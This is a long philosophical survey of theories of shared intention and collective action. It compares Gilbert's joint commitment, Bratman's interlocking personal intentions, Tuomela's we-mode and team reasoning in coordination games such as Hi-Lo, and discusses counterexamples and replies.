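Deborah Tollefsen's version of the charge concerns what people must understand to commit themselves. Believing something as a body seems to be the same as being a plural subject that believes it. Gilbert wrote in 1989 that people form a plural subject by showing that they are willing to be part of one. They would then need the concept of a plural subject before they could create one. Gilbert replied that "plural subject" is only her technical name for people who are jointly committed, so the term does not appear in the account of how they become jointly committed.

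The Internet Encyclopedia still finds it implausible that ordinary people understand anything so technical. But emulating a single believer requires only the idea of one person with a belief, and children who pretend together to be a horse do something similar. The idea of binding themselves as one is harder to attribute to ordinary people. Gilbert could say that people show they have this idea when they complain, as Marta does, even if they could not put it into words.

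*Collectivity and Circularity* tries to avoid the difficulty for theories of collective action in general by proposing that participants need only a causal notion of doing something together, which does not presuppose intention. This would not be enough for Gilbert, because on her account the parties have to understand what they are expressing their readiness for.

Smith defends her by comparing a joint commitment to the state of having promised. To be in that state is just to have made a promise and neither kept it nor been released from it. In the same way, a joint commitment lasts because people once made it and have not yet fulfilled or cancelled it. Smith adds that an agreement is enough to create a joint commitment, and that agreements are already familiar.

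The comparison makes joint commitments less mysterious, but the appeal to agreements helps less, since Gilbert explains agreements as joint commitments too. Smith later argued, more radically, in a paper in Preyer and Peter's collection *The Joint Commitment Account* (2018), that people can jointly commit themselves without afterwards being in any joint state. If he is right, Bob and Lily's exchange leaves them only with obligations to each other.

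### Shared intentions that nobody means to carry out

Gilbert's second argument for disjunction, after Ned and Olive, starts from Bratman's point that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. Gilbert thinks that as soon as two people agree to go to the library, either of them can truly say, "We intend to go to the library." They can therefore share the intention even if neither personally intends to go. Bratman concludes instead that if neither intends to go, they do not share an intention, so the agreement was not enough to create one.

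In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman applies this to Marta and José. Suppose they agree to walk to the bank, but Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway there and José plans to complain about his knee. The agreement may give each of them grounds to criticise the other. But an intention is supposed to explain why people's actions fit together, and Marta's and José's plans would instead explain why their walk breaks down. He concludes that Gilbert has described what people who act together normally owe each other and mistaken this for acting together.

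Kopec and Miller's *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* (2018) turns the same point into a counterexample. During a war, a government asks for volunteers to build a bridge. Every volunteer is a conscientious objector who secretly wants to obstruct the war effort. They all publicly agree to build the bridge and appear to work well together, but one loses a crucial piece of equipment, another mixes the concrete wrongly, and the bridge is never finished. An official who realises what is going on tells her superior that the volunteers do not share an intention to build the bridge. Kopec and Miller think this is obviously true, yet the volunteers seem to have done everything a joint commitment requires.

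Gilbert could reply that they have not, because she requires each party to be ready for the commitment, not just to say so. Kopec and Miller foresee this reply and change the story so that the volunteers sincerely intend to build the bridge, but later learn that the war is unjust and start to sabotage the work. The official's remark still seems true. Kopec and Miller also ask why personal intentions should matter so much when people form a shared intention, but not at all afterwards.

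Gilbert can answer that being ready to be bound is different from intending to comply, as when someone sincerely accepts a debt that he doubts he will pay. She can therefore require real readiness at the start without requiring a personal intention at any time. But this does not resolve the problem in the example, because it makes it easier for even the original saboteurs to be jointly committed, and the later ones certainly are. She would have to say that the saboteurs share an intention to build the bridge while they are all working to stop it.

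She might accept this, as she does for Ned and Olive. The volunteers are still open to rebuke from each other, since none of them knows that the others are saboteurs too. But the official has to decide whether to expect a bridge, and relying on the joint commitment would mislead her. Likewise, Pam could use Olive's answer to work out what Ned and Olive owed each other, but if she went ahead to meet them at the top, they wouldn't arrive.

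### Acting together without a commitment

Kopec and Miller's other counterexample concerns people who seem to share an intention but are not committed. A supermarket manager stops two strangers and offers each a 500-dollar gift certificate if together they can bring the four ingredients of an ice cream sundae to a checkout within twenty seconds. The cherries and peanuts are on one side of the shop, and the ice cream and whipped cream on the other. The buzzer sounds before they can discuss a plan. Each runs to the nearer side, glances back to check that the other is doing the same, and returns in time.

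The shoppers appear to have acted together, and Kopec and Miller say that everyone in the debate, including Gilbert, thinks joint action requires a shared intention. But Kopec and Miller think that if one shopper had given up and gone back to her ordinary shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, since she had never agreed to take part.

Gilbert could insist that a rebuke would be in order. Kopec and Miller answer that the abandoned shopper might well be irritated, but this would not show that he has a right to complain. Any apparent obligation may come from the general duty to help someone when doing so requires little sacrifice. They suggest testing this by changing the prize to congratulations over the loudspeaker, which would do neither shopper much good. The feeling that the deserter owes the other shopper something should then disappear. For many readers it probably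 will, though someone who shares Gilbert's intuitions could still say that the deserter let her partner down.

A better reply for Gilbert is that the shoppers committed themselves without words. If Jake and Kirsten can do this partly by exchanging glances, perhaps the shoppers did it by running in opposite directions and looking back. But a person may look back only to see what someone else is doing, as a driver does before changing lanes. If that were enough to express readiness, people would often commit themselves to strangers without meaning to.

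Miller gives a case in which the participants do not exchange even a glance. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent hotel rooms, locked in and unable to communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert their keys within five minutes, and it is common knowledge between them that each wants one. Both insert their keys. Neither has expressed any readiness to the other, so on Gilbert's account they are not jointly committed. If a fly had distracted John and he had missed his chance, Mary might have been annoyed, but Miller thinks John would not have wronged her.

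Gilbert can deny that John and Mary act together in her sense, and say that each only relied on what the other could be expected to do. This is plausible for two people who never meet, but less plausible for the shoppers, who run for a prize that neither can win alone and watch each other as they run.

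## Shared intention as interlocking personal intentions

Michael Bratman tries to explain how people act together without appealing to joint commitments or group minds. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines that you and I are walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger walks beside us at the same pace. We all avoid bumping into each other, and each of us may know what the others are doing and act as suits him best given what they do. Game theorists would call this an equilibrium, but it isn't enough for walking together, since the stranger may be looking for a way to hold us up. Bratman thinks the difference is that you and I share an intention to walk together, and that we can share it just by having ordinary intentions that are connected in the right way.

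Bratman begins with what intentions do for one person. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan means he needs to buy a ticket to Boston and can't buy one to Paris for the same dates, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. He would be irrational if he never worked out how to get there, made conflicting plans, or kept reconsidering the trip for no reason. By contrast, someone who merely believes he will offend somebody at a party doesn't have to find a way to do it.

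### What a shared intention does

Bratman's method is to ask what a shared intention does, and then to look for attitudes of individuals that would do the same. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, explains the three jobs with a couple who intend to cook dinner together:

- Coordinating action: one of them cooks part of the meal and the other cooks the rest.
- Coordinating planning: if she isn't planning to buy the vegetables, he plans to buy them.
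- Framing bargaining: if they disagree, they argue about what to have for dinner and not about tomorrow's breakfast.

Bratman thinks that if a set of individual attitudes would normally do all three jobs, we have reason to call it a shared intention. He originally presented his conditions as necessary and sufficient. But *A Dual Aspect Theory of Shared Intention* (Alonso 2016) notes that Bratman later claimed only that they are sufficient, because other combinations of attitudes might do the same jobs.

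This change protects him from some of Gilbert's examples. If Ned and Olive share an intention to reach the top of the hill when neither personally intends to get there, it follows at most that Bratman's conditions are unnecessary. To refute the weaker claim, a critic needs an example of people who meet all the conditions but don't share an intention. However, the change also means that an observer can't conclude that a group has no shared intention just because it doesn't meet the conditions.

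### Building the conditions

Suppose you and I are going to cook dinner, and each of us intends only to do our own part. I intend to make a side dish and you intend to bake a cake. Neither of us is under any pressure to make sure there is a main course, so we may never produce a dinner. Shapiro uses this case to explain why Bratman starts with the broader intention, held by each of us, that *we* cook dinner.

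But I could carry out my intention that we cook dinner by grabbing your hands and using them to chop the vegetables. We would have cooked dinner in a sense, but I would have used you as a tool. Bratman makes the same point with two people who each say "we are going for a walk" as a mafioso might, meaning to drag the other along. He therefore requires the intentions to interlock, so that each of us intends that we cook partly because the other intends it.

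People with interlocking intentions can still trick each other. Suppose you plan to deglaze the pan with water, but I would prefer wine. I secretly replace the water in your measuring cup with wine, and you pour it in. Your intention helped to produce the dinner, but I bypassed your plan for producing it. So each of us must also intend that we cook by way of meshing subplans, which are detailed plans that we can carry out together. They need not be the same. Your plan to use the oven meshes with my plan to use the hob, and it doesn't matter if I am cooking to save money and you are cooking for fun.

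We must each intend the subplans to mesh, rather than have them mesh by luck. With that intention, a disagreement about the wine is a problem for us to solve, and we will normally discuss it or compromise. We might still fail to agree and give up on cooking together.

An intention of this kind also gives me a reason to help you. Since your cooking is part of what I intend, I would be irrational if I did nothing when you couldn't open the tomatoes and I easily could. The stranger on Fifth Avenue expects you to keep walking, but he doesn't intend it. If you tripped, he could rearrange his plans and leave you there. Bratman allows that help may sometimes be too burdensome to offer, but he thinks the central cases include some willingness to help.

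We also need to know about each other's intentions. If I hid mine, we could hardly decide together who should shop. Bratman therefore includes common knowledge of all the conditions. Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, points out that some philosophers now doubt that shared intention requires common knowledge. Their doubt is a problem only for someone who claims that common knowledge is necessary.

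Finally, our intentions must be interdependent. Other things being equal, each of us would keep intending that we cook if and only if the other did. Bratman mentions three possible reasons for this: we might not enjoy cooking alone, we might need each other's help to succeed, or we might have exchanged promises. So a promise can support a shared intention without being part of what a shared intention is.

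Putting these together, you and I share an intention to do something, which Bratman calls J, if:

1. Each of us intends that we J.
2. Each intends that we J by way of both our intentions and meshing subplans.
3. Each intention persists if and only if the other does, other things being equal.
4. All of this is common knowledge between us.

For us to carry out the intention together, it must also lead to J through our responding to each other as we act. Shapiro gives Bratman's example of two people who plan a duet but then sing by their watches, each coming in at an agreed time without listening to the other. They don't sing together in the relevant sense, even though they planned the duet together.

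These conditions may seem too complicated for people who just decide to make dinner. Bratman replies that nobody has to think them through. I may consciously intend only that we cook, while the rest shows up in my dispositions, such as adjusting when you change the menu or being annoyed with myself when I get in your way. This is plausible for adults and suggests behavior an observer might look for, though someone could also adjust to another person's movements just to avoid a collision.

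Bratman thinks the coordination follows from each person's own rationality, so he doesn't need a separate rule requiring groups to be consistent. I have to make my plans consistent and find means to my ends, and one of my ends is a dinner that you help to cook in a way that fits your plans. I therefore have to take your plans into account, and you have to take mine into account for the same reason.

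Bratman also doesn't need a group that intends. He grants that two people can together be the cause of a dinner, but he thinks a subject of intentions must have a fairly rich web of attitudes, and two people who intend to cook may share hardly any other attitudes. Smith uses this point to object that if intentions always belong to such a web, then what Bratman calls a shared intention isn't really an intention, and "shared intention" may be just a convenient label for his conditions. Bratman could accept this without losing much, since the individual intentions would still explain how the dinner got made.

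### The neutral reading of "we cook dinner"

Bratman's first condition would be circular if "we cook dinner" already meant that we cook it *together* in the sense he wants to explain. Searle avoided a similar problem by treating we-intentions as primitive. Bratman instead reads the phrase neutrally, so that it applies whether or not the people are cooperating. Shapiro could truly say of himself and his neighbour, "We cooked dinner last night," if each had made his own dinner in his own kitchen. Likewise, you and I "travel to Boston together" in the neutral sense if we happen to be on the same plane.

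On this reading, an activity is cooperative because of how it comes about. The neighbours meet the neutral description, but neither intends that they both cook by way of each other's intentions and meshing subplans. The word "we" also needn't presuppose a group with a mind. It can refer to you and me, or to some loosely defined collection of people, as in Bratman's example of someone who sees a plane crash and intends that those in his part of the park run towards it.

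Some activities are harder to describe neutrally. Two people can't have a conversation, for example, by independently doing things that happen to add up to one. For these cases, Bratman borrows the philosopher Christopher Kutz's suggestion that we first explain shared intention using simple activities such as walking. People can then use the resulting idea in more complex intentions, such as the intention to have a conversation. This avoids the circle if there are enough simple cases to start from. It also makes the account of conversation less direct than the account of cooking.

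### Can I settle what is partly up to you?

In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) raises a different problem for the first condition. He begins by distinguishing goals from intentions. An academic can have the goals of winning a research fellowship and getting a visiting professorship in the same year, even if she knows she can't take both. She applies for both and lets the institutions decide. But she can't rationally *intend* to take both, because an intention settles what she will do, and she can't settle a question in two incompatible ways. She also can't settle a question that isn't up to her.

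Suppose we decide to lift a heavy sofa together. If I have settled that we will lift it, there seems to be nothing left for you to settle. Yet Bratman's account requires both of us to settle the same question, which according to Velleman demands "more discretion than there is to go around." If we each settled only whether to lift our own end, and hoped that the other end would go up too, we would share a goal but not an intention.

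Bratman replied that I can settle what we do by way of your free choice. Suppose I can reliably predict that if I intend that we lift the sofa, you will intend it too, partly because I do. I also know that we will lift it if and only if we both intend to. Whether we lift the sofa then depends on my intention, although I have no authority over you. You can reason in the same way about me.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares intending a joint action to intending to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon. The sunshine isn't up to me, but I can still have the intention if I can reasonably expect the sun to shine. A partner differs from the weather because a friend's help is voluntary even when I can predict it. The interlocking condition also means that I intend us to lift the sofa partly because she intends it, and nothing similar is involved in expecting sunshine.

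In a footnote to the published version of his paper, Velleman says he is convinced that Bratman has refuted the objection. He adds only that intentions about what "we" will do leave the problem of shared discretion in place but give it a form in which it can be solved. Bratman's reply depends on interdependence, however, and Shapiro describes a case in which interdependence seems to fail. Abel, Baker and Charlie want to throw a party, and each is happy to do it as long as at least one of the others helps. If Abel drops out, Baker and Charlie will go ahead without him, so Abel's intention doesn't seem to settle anything.

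Shapiro suggests that Bratman could answer that, without Abel, the other two can no longer intend that *all three* of them throw the party, and have to form a new intention about a party for which only two are responsible. This seems right for three friends, though Shapiro doubts it would work for thousands of employees who don't know who the others are.

Velleman based his own solution on an idea from Gilbert's early work. One person says "I will if you will," the other replies "Well, I will if you will," and together they settle what neither could settle alone. Velleman takes each to mean that he is willing if the other is willing, because if each were waiting for the other to act, neither would start. Roth objected that this may still settle nothing. If I intend to go only if you do, and you intend to go only if I do, it follows only that I intend to go if I intend to go.

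Rachar answers by making the condition part of the intention. I already intend to go for a walk if you intend likewise, and this intention becomes active when I learn that you have a matching one. This is a second way to build a shared intention from ordinary individual attitudes. It need not conflict with Bratman's account, since he claims only to have found one set of attitudes that is sufficient for shared intention.

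### Shared intention without obligation

Bratman's conditions do not require that the participants owe each other anything. Suppose we share an intention to go to Boston, and I knowingly fail to get on the plane. Bratman says that I am irrational, other things being equal, because what I did conflicts with what I intend. Deciding whether I have also wronged you requires a moral principle as well as facts about our plans.

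He uses the principle from Scanlon that Gilbert rejects. Roughly, people should meet the expectations about their conduct that they have intentionally created in others. Most shared intentions arise from agreements, assurances or encouragement to rely on someone, so most of them create obligations. If I assure you that I will cook with you tonight, and you turn down another invitation because of it, I normally owe it to you to turn up. The principle explains why obligations are so common in joint action, but it also implies that they should be absent when nobody has created expectations, or when something cancels the moral force of those expectations.

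Bratman thinks people can share an intention without being obligated to each other. For example, two fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, sing a duet after each has told the other "no obligations". Members of an audience spontaneously applaud a superb performance. Two people meet by chance in the street, walk together for a moment and part. If one of them stopped early, the other might be surprised but would have no right to complain.

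Gilbert has replied to a version of the duet example by suggesting that the singers do have obligations, but have made a side agreement that each may proceed as if they had none. This is possible, but it makes her view very hard to test, because she takes the singers to have obligations whether they say nothing about them or explicitly reject them. People who say "no obligations" often mean to stop an obligation from arising, not to ignore one they already have.

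A better argument for Bratman's view is that it can explain how people coordinate. In a string quartet, the cellist matches her playing to the viola because she intends that they play the piece together, with plans that mesh. Bratman thinks this intention and the players' skill explain how they keep together, whether or not they owe each other anything. The supermarket shoppers who raced for sundae ingredients may be similar, since each could intend that they both succeed, and know that neither can win alone, without having promised anything.

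Gilbert can answer that joint commitments coordinate people more reliably, because no one person can cancel them just by changing their mind. This seems important when somebody is tempted to quit a long project, but it does less to explain how a cellist adjusts from one bar to the next.

### When the joint action is wrong

The two sides disagree most sharply about wrongful joint actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pillager and a plunderer raiding a village together, with the plunderer slacking in his search for loot. Bratman thinks the pillager isn't entitled to hold him to his part, since nobody can be obligated to help with something so wrong. Yet the two are plainly raiding the village together. If Bratman is right about both points, shared intention doesn't always involve obligation.

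Gilbert would reply, as she does about Ulrich and Vance, that the plunderer still owes the pillager his help, though not morally. The pillager's anger doesn't settle the disagreement. Gilbert can treat it as a sign that he recognises a genuine claim, while Bratman says that in such cases the demand may be "bluff", a term from the philosopher Bernard Williams, meaning that the pillager insists on help he isn't owed.

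Suppose instead that the plunderer stops out of sudden shame and takes none of the loot. Gilbert's account implies that he still owes the pillager his help, but many people would find it strange to say that he owes the pillager anything. The lazy plunderer seems more open to complaint, but this may be because he expects a full share for less work. That complaint is about fairness, which Gilbert separates from the obligations of joint commitment. The example therefore gives her less support than it first seems to, though it doesn't rule out a non-moral obligation that matters very little beside the villagers' claims.

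Alonso thinks both sides draw the wrong lesson from such cases. On many views, a promise made under threat or a promise to do something immoral creates no obligation. Yet we still understand promises partly through the obligations they normally create, rather than treating obligation as something that merely tends to accompany promising. Likewise, Alonso argues, a shared intention could always include a basis for obligations, even if special circumstances sometimes stop the obligations from arising. He finds this basis largely in the participants' reliance on each other.

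He also notes that shared intentions don't always do the coordinating jobs that Bratman considers central. Someone paralysed by fear may fail to do her part although she still has the intention. If such exceptions don't rule out coordination as part of the nature of shared intention, exceptions alone shouldn't rule out obligation either. This is a good reply to the argument from immoral cases, but it doesn't answer the argument from the quartet, which is about explanation and would apply even if the players always had obligations. Bratman has said that a necessary link to obligation would concern the consequences of shared intention rather than its nature.

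### Small groups of equals

Bratman limits his account to what he calls modest sociality, small-scale shared activity in which nobody has authority over anybody else. The account covers two people singing a duet or friends going to New York, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. Smith notes that Bratman's 2014 book, *Shared Agency*, also sets aside groups within legal institutions and groups whose membership changes.

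These limits fit the way Bratman builds his account. The couple in the kitchen choose between wine and water by adjusting to each other, whereas someone in charge could settle it with an order. Each of them also knows whose intention their own depends on, and can expect the other to notice and respond if it changes. Bratman says that interlocking and interdependence become more complicated in larger groups, but he doesn't try to work out how. He hopes that understanding the simple cases will help with law and democracy, but his conditions are for people who can keep track of one another's plans.

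## The we-mode: thinking and acting as a group member

Most volunteers in an election campaign never learn one another's plans, so they can't fit their plans together as Bratman's cooks do. But each can ask what the campaign needs from her and do it. Raimo Tuomela built his later account of collective attitudes on this ability to think and act as a member of a group, which he called the we-mode. He contrasted it with the I-mode, in which people think and act as private persons. Schmitz (2017), in *What is a mode account of collective intentionality?*, traces the term "we-mode" to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars.

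Someone acting as a private person can still care about a group and work hard for it. Tuomela called this the pro-group I-mode, and his critics doubt that it differs from the we-mode.

### One volunteer in three modes

Suppose Nadia spends her Saturdays delivering leaflets for a political party. In the I-mode, she might do it because she hopes the party will give her a job. In the pro-group I-mode, she does it because she personally wants the party to win. Tuomela and Tuomela, in *Cooperation and Trust in Group Context*, describe someone in this mode as only privately committed and in full control of her actions. In the we-mode, she would think "We will achieve our goal", and the party would have authority over her part in achieving it.

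On an ordinary Saturday, Nadia would put the same leaflets through the same doors in all three modes. The table shows where Tuomela's account implies her behaviour would differ.

| Situation | I-mode | Pro-group I-mode | We-mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organiser sends her to a street where she thinks nobody will vote for the party | Goes if it will help her get the job | Goes to a better street if she thinks that will win more votes | May object, but goes unless the party changes its plan |
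| A friend invites her away for the weekend | Goes if she would enjoy it more than she values the job prospects | Goes if she thinks the party can manage without her | Asks the party to release her first |
| She finishes her streets early | Goes home | Helps wherever she thinks she is most useful | Asks what else the plan requires |

These are only tendencies. In the pro-group I-mode, Nadia might still go to the hopeless street because she thinks campaigns fail when volunteers ignore instructions. She might also switch modes during the day, though Tuomela denied that a single action can be in both the I-mode and the we-mode.

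### The ethos and the three marks of the we-mode

In the we-mode, Nadia acts on the party's ethos. Tuomela used "ethos" for the goals, values, beliefs, standards, norms, practices and traditions that make a group what it is and give its members reasons to act, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Philosophy of Sociality*. A party's ethos might include winning elections, lowering rents and letting members choose the candidates. Nadia would be in the we-mode if she and the other members accepted these aims for the party, but not if she just promoted them as personal ends.

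Someone in the we-mode acts for a group reason, which is a fact about what the group has accepted or is aiming at. In *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, Tuomela gives the example of a club that plans to paint its clubhouse. The plan can be a member's reason to help even if she has no private reason to. The club's own reason for painting is different, and might be that the walls are peeling. Likewise, the party may distribute leaflets because they raise turnout, while Nadia delivers them because that is the party's plan.

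A we-mode goal also meets the collectivity condition, which means that one member cannot achieve the goal as a member of the group unless every other member does too. If the party wins the seat, all its members have achieved this goal, including those who were ill on polling day. But if each volunteer hopes for a job with the party, one may get one while the rest do not.

This condition does not separate the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode. If every volunteer privately wants the party to win, a victory gives them all what they want. Ludwig made a similar point about Bratman's cooks, who each intend that *we* cook dinner and so succeed or fail together. Tuomela was willing to accept this for individualistic accounts but thought the explanation differed in the we-mode. When a group in the we-mode builds a bridge, each member accepts one goal as "our goal". In the I-mode, several people each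 have the goal of building a bridge together, and the group's goal is just these personal goals taken together. Since both groups end up with a bridge, the two modes have to be distinguished mainly by the other two marks.

The last mark of the we-mode is collective commitment. The members bind themselves to the goal as a group, and each shares in a commitment that nobody could have alone. Each is committed to the goal, the group's ethos and the other members. A member normally needs the group's permission to drop out, so Tuomela expected collective commitments to be harder to give up than private ones, unless the private ones rested on an agreement.

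### From doing one's part to the we-mode

Tuomela did not always think collective intentions were irreducible. In 1988, he and Kaarlo Miller built a we-intention out of a person's intention to do her part and her beliefs about the situation and the other participants. Searle meant his example of the selfish business graduates to refute this analysis, and Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, add another objection, which a fishing example illustrates. Two people fish in the same waters, and each does better by taking a large catch, whatever the other does, so both take one and the stock runs down. Each intends to take a large catch, expects the other to do the same, and knows that the other expects this. They seem to meet the core conditions for a we-intention, but they are not overfishing *together* in the way that people sing a duet together.

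Tuomela and Miller had restricted their analysis to "joint social actions", in which each person acts so that the participants succeed in the whole action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* also defends them by arguing that people in this situation don't think of themselves as doing their *parts* in anything. This deals with the fishing case. But Gold and Sugden object that such restrictions rely on an intuitive idea of joint action, which the analysis was supposed to explain.

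In *We-intentions revisited* (2005), Tuomela kept the main lines of the analysis and added the Bulletin Board View of how joint intentions begin. On this view, people who share enough background understanding can form a joint intention without first agreeing to it, as volunteers might by signing a list on a noticeboard.

By the time of *The Philosophy of Sociality* (2007), Tuomela was arguing that we-mode attitudes cannot be reduced to I-mode ones. Two people may lift a table because each personally intends that they lift it, or they may lift it as a group, for reasons that come from the group's ethos. In either case, only individuals have the attitudes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews therefore places him between Bratman and Gilbert.

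Tuomela's *Social Ontology* (2013) has more to say about organised groups such as companies and governments. He called such a group a group agent but described its intentions and beliefs as fictitious: "it is not literally true that it intends or believes". A company can still change the world because its members act on the attitudes they ascribe to it. Pettit thinks that a group can literally have attitudes if it works in the right way. Schmitz objects to the word "fictitious" because IBM is not a fictional company like Ewing Oil in the television series *Dallas*. Tuomela did not mean that it was, but Schmitz cannot find another clear sense in which a real company's attitudes are fictions.

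### Collective commitment and joint commitment

Tuomela's collective commitment resembles Gilbert's joint commitment in that nobody can make one alone or, normally, leave it without the others' agreement. But a joint commitment binds those who openly expressed their readiness for it, even if they had no previous connection, while a collective commitment binds people as members of a group. The group usually exists already, though its members may still be forming it. Since such a group can survive changes in its membership, a new volunteer for a political party can share in a commitment that the party had before she joined.

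The commitments also bind people differently. On Gilbert's account, each party owes it to the others to do their part. Tuomela held that a collective commitment always involves some kind of "ought", which may be prudential, legal, moral or merely technical. A technical "ought" concerns what has to happen for the intention to succeed. In this sense, José ought to keep walking if he and Marta are to reach the bank, but it does not follow that he owes it to her.

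A group's rules are not necessarily moral either. *Group Morality and Moral Groups* (2021) notes that *Social Ontology* allows that a group of criminals may follow their "group morality" without behaving morally. Tuomela and Gilbert therefore agree that people can be bound to take part in something they ought not to do.

Tuomela's account differs from Gilbert's in what it implies about people who do not intend to do what they agreed to do. Chant, Hindriks and Preyer, in *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, explain that joint intentions, on Tuomela's account, consist of the members' we-intentions. Kopec and Miller's saboteurs do not intend to do their parts in building the bridge, so on this account they do not jointly intend to build it, which is what the official reported.

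In a review of *Social Ontology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Seumas Miller objects that Tuomela used "commitment" in two senses. Someone about to act may be committed in the sense that it is too late to reconsider, while someone who has made a promise is committed in the sense of having an obligation. Miller thinks that a joint intention involves only the first kind of commitment, but that Tuomela needed the second.

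The technical "ought" that any intention gives rise to cannot explain why Nadia would need permission to leave, because it normally disappears when a person gives up the intention. Tuomela could reply that the goal belongs to the party, so she cannot cancel it by herself. That explains why the party still has the goal after she goes, but not why she has to stay until it releases her. He also said that members give the group part of their authority over themselves. This would explain why she needs permission, but only if joining the party involved giving up that authority.

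### Is the account circular?

Tuomela, who accused Gilbert of circularity, is open to the same charge. In *Social Ontology*, he explained we-mode attitudes partly in terms of what the members of a group collectively accept. But he also said that people collectively accept something when they come to share a we-mode attitude, so someone who understood neither idea could not learn one from the other.

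Tuomela replied to a related criticism by saying that he was offering elucidations, not definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that circularity matters more for some purposes than for others. It would not prevent someone from showing that a collective action consists only of individuals with certain attitudes, even if those attitudes involve the idea of acting collectively. But it would be a problem for someone who wanted to explain collective action to a person who had no idea of it.

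Tuomela also explained more than Searle, who treated we-intentions as primitive. Tuomela described what the we-mode does, so we can look for it by checking whether Nadia follows the party's plan when she disagrees with it, or whether she asks before leaving.

### Must members share their reasons?

According to Tuomela, people who intend something in the we-mode share a group reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. For example, one party might support a new railway to reduce pollution, and the other to raise the value of its supporters' land.

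Tuomela could reply that a group reason need not be anyone's ultimate motive. Both parties might accept that the legislature has to decide where the railway goes, and act on that as legislators, while disagreeing about why the railway is worth building. This seems right for legislators who take the legislature's work seriously. But others may vote for the law only because their party tells them to. They would be in the we-mode as party members and not as legislators, yet their votes would still help to pass it. Tuomela can allow for this, since he also recognised I-mode joint intentions. So people can do a great deal together, even in a formal institution, without sharing the we-mode.

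A loose group may have no common ethos to give its members reasons. Tuomela assumed that the subgroups of a larger group share a core ethos, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this is true of cultures or extended circles of friends. Ann may share interests with Ben, and Ben with Carla, while Ann and Carla have nothing in common. Tuomela did say that an ethos could consist of only a few shared ends that nobody has thought about, but a circle of friends may not have even one end that everyone in it shares.

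### A third kind of attitude, or a belief about one's role?

Nadia *intends* to deliver leaflets in all three of Tuomela's modes, so the modes do not differ as intending differs from hoping. Tuomela said that the I-mode and the we-mode do not differ in the type of attitude or in its content, and Seumas Miller asks what else the difference could be. Tuomela suggested that the subject who intends is "we" in the we-mode and "I" in the I-mode. Miller thinks this replaces a mysterious kind of attitude with a mysterious collective agent. Schmid (2017), in *The subject of “We intend”*, agrees that mode accounts turn out to be about the subject, but he does not find plural subjects mysterious.

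Suppose a hiker likes walking in the rain but most of her companions do not. Rain gives her a reason to stay in the lodge as a member of the group, but not as a private person. Schmitz argues that this difference should show up in what she thinks. On the reading of Tuomela he finds most plausible, people in the we-mode are more likely to think about the group's ethos, their obligations to it and the fact that they are all in the same boat. But this puts the collective element in the content of their thoughts, as Bratman did. Schmitz himself proposes that people also represent the position from which they intend something, as in "As members of the committee, we intend…"

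In both the we-mode and the pro-group I-mode, Nadia knows that she is a volunteer and that the organiser has given her the hopeless street. The difference is whether she lets these facts settle where she goes. So the we-mode looks more like a readiness to act on a certain kind of reason than like a belief or a new type of attitude.

Seumas Miller would say that private persons can have this readiness too. He thinks acting as a group member is just pursuing an individual end that each person has interdependently with the others. In *Joint Actions*, he concludes that if the we-mode cannot be separated from the pro-group I-mode, we should explain collective intentions in individual terms. Tuomela conceded that people in the I-mode can sometimes achieve the same results, for example by making and keeping agreements. If Nadia had promised the organiser to follow his instructions, someone who watched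 her walk to the hopeless street could not tell which mode she was in. But Tuomela thought the two modes lead to different results in some problems where people must coordinate without communicating, because only we-mode reasoning then lets each of them work out what to do.

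## Team reasoning and preferences held as a group member

The simplest coordination problem of this kind is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low, and what they get depends on both choices.

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost everyone chooses High. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) mentions an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two versions of the game. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and only a ninth more in the other, but 54 students chose High in each. *Approaching Collectivity Collectively* describes a sporting version by the economist Robert Sugden. A footballer must pass left or right just as her team-mate chooses which way to run. Both should obviously choose right,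 since they have an 11 per cent chance of scoring if they do, 10 per cent if both choose left, and none if they choose differently.

Yet standard game theory can't explain why. It assumes that each player looks for the best reply to what she expects the other to do. In Hi-Lo, you should choose High if you think there is more than a one in three chance that the other player will. But her choice depends in the same way on what she expects from you. If you both expect High, you will both choose it and be right, and the same is true of Low. Each pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only her own choice. Even if it is common knowledge that both players are rational, you can't work out from this which equilibrium to expect.

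You both do better if you both choose High, but that is a reason for a pair of choices, and each player controls only one. You could also reason that the other player might choose at random, which would make High the better bet. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to have to assume that someone is imperfectly rational to explain such an obvious choice.

### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning starts with the question "What should we do?" A player finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High, so each chooses High.

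Gold and Sugden argue that team reasoning requires common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, that they all want to achieve the same objective, and that one combination of actions achieves it best. Members identify with a group, in this sense, when they think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. If the group has only one member, team reasoning is the same as ordinary individual reasoning.

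In these steps, neither player predicts what the other will choose and then responds to it. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* quotes an early statement by Sugden that a team member does her part without asking whether doing so helps, given what the others do. It is enough that the plan would achieve the team's objective if everyone followed it.

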